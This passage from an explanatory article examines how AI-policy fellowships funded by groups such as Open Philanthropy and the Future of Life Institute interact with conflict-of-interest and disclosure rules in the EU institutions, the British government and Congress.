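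The other reply is that officials answer to their employer. A spokesperson for Senator Martin Heinrich said that the senator makes the decisions and that senior staff always supervise his fellow. This reply is convincing when the supervisor knows enough to disagree. But an office often takes a fellow because nobody there understands the subject, and then the supervisor has to trust the advice or ask someone else. A simple safeguard would be to ask a digital rights group and a company for their views on the same draft.

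Zwetsloot also said that Horizon does not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. But Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". Open Philanthropy also welcomed ideological diversity in that document, so it is weak evidence that Horizon screened for belief, though better evidence of what the funder hoped for.

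### Disclosure and conflict-of-interest rules

The main rules in Brussels are in the EU's Staff Regulations, which also cover most temporary and contract staff. In London, they are in the Civil Service Code, the civil service's management rules and the business appointment rules, which cover jobs people take after leaving government.

| Situation | EU institutions | British government and Parliament |
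|---|---|---|
| Before or on starting | Candidates declare actual or potential conflicts of interest | Officials declare relevant interests to their department |
| Outside money or work | Officials need permission | Officials need permission if it could conflict with their job |
| A decision that affects a private interest | The official must report it and may have to hand over the case | The department decides how to manage it |
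| After leaving | Former staff report new jobs for two years; the institution can impose conditions or refuse | Former officials may need approval for up to two years |
| Outside help for a legislator | Members of the European Parliament declare staff or money from third parties | MPs register significant outside support |

British officials have not always explained how they apply these rules. The taskforce promised in its first progress report that its appointments would follow the science department's normal policy on conflicts of interest and the business appointment rules. When Byline Times asked what this meant in practice, the department did not reply.

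The conflict-of-interest rules deal mainly with money and jobs. A fellow whose placement ended before she joined the AI Office no longer receives outside money, and a past grant is not normally a conflict. An opinion about AI risk does not count as an interest either. Counting it would be impractical, because the AI Office would have few qualified applicants if it rejected everyone with firm views on AI. If one school of thought has too much influence in an office, the remedy is to recruit from several backgrounds.

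Experts on the AI Act's Scientific Panel disclose more than junior officials, who usually have no public declaration of interests. The experts must publish one and be independent of AI providers. Foundation grants don't disqualify them, because a foundation is not a provider, but outsiders can look for those grants in the declarations.

Stretton wanted a much stricter rule for Congress, under which fellows could not work on any issue where their funder has policy interests. In Brussels, such a rule would prevent most of what Talos wants to do. The Future of Life Institute, for example, gave Talos $129,000, according to its *Talos Network* (2026). It also hosts fellows and lobbies on the AI Act. Under Stretton's rule, a fellow paid from that grant could work for a member of the European Parliament on fisheries, but not on general-purpose AI.
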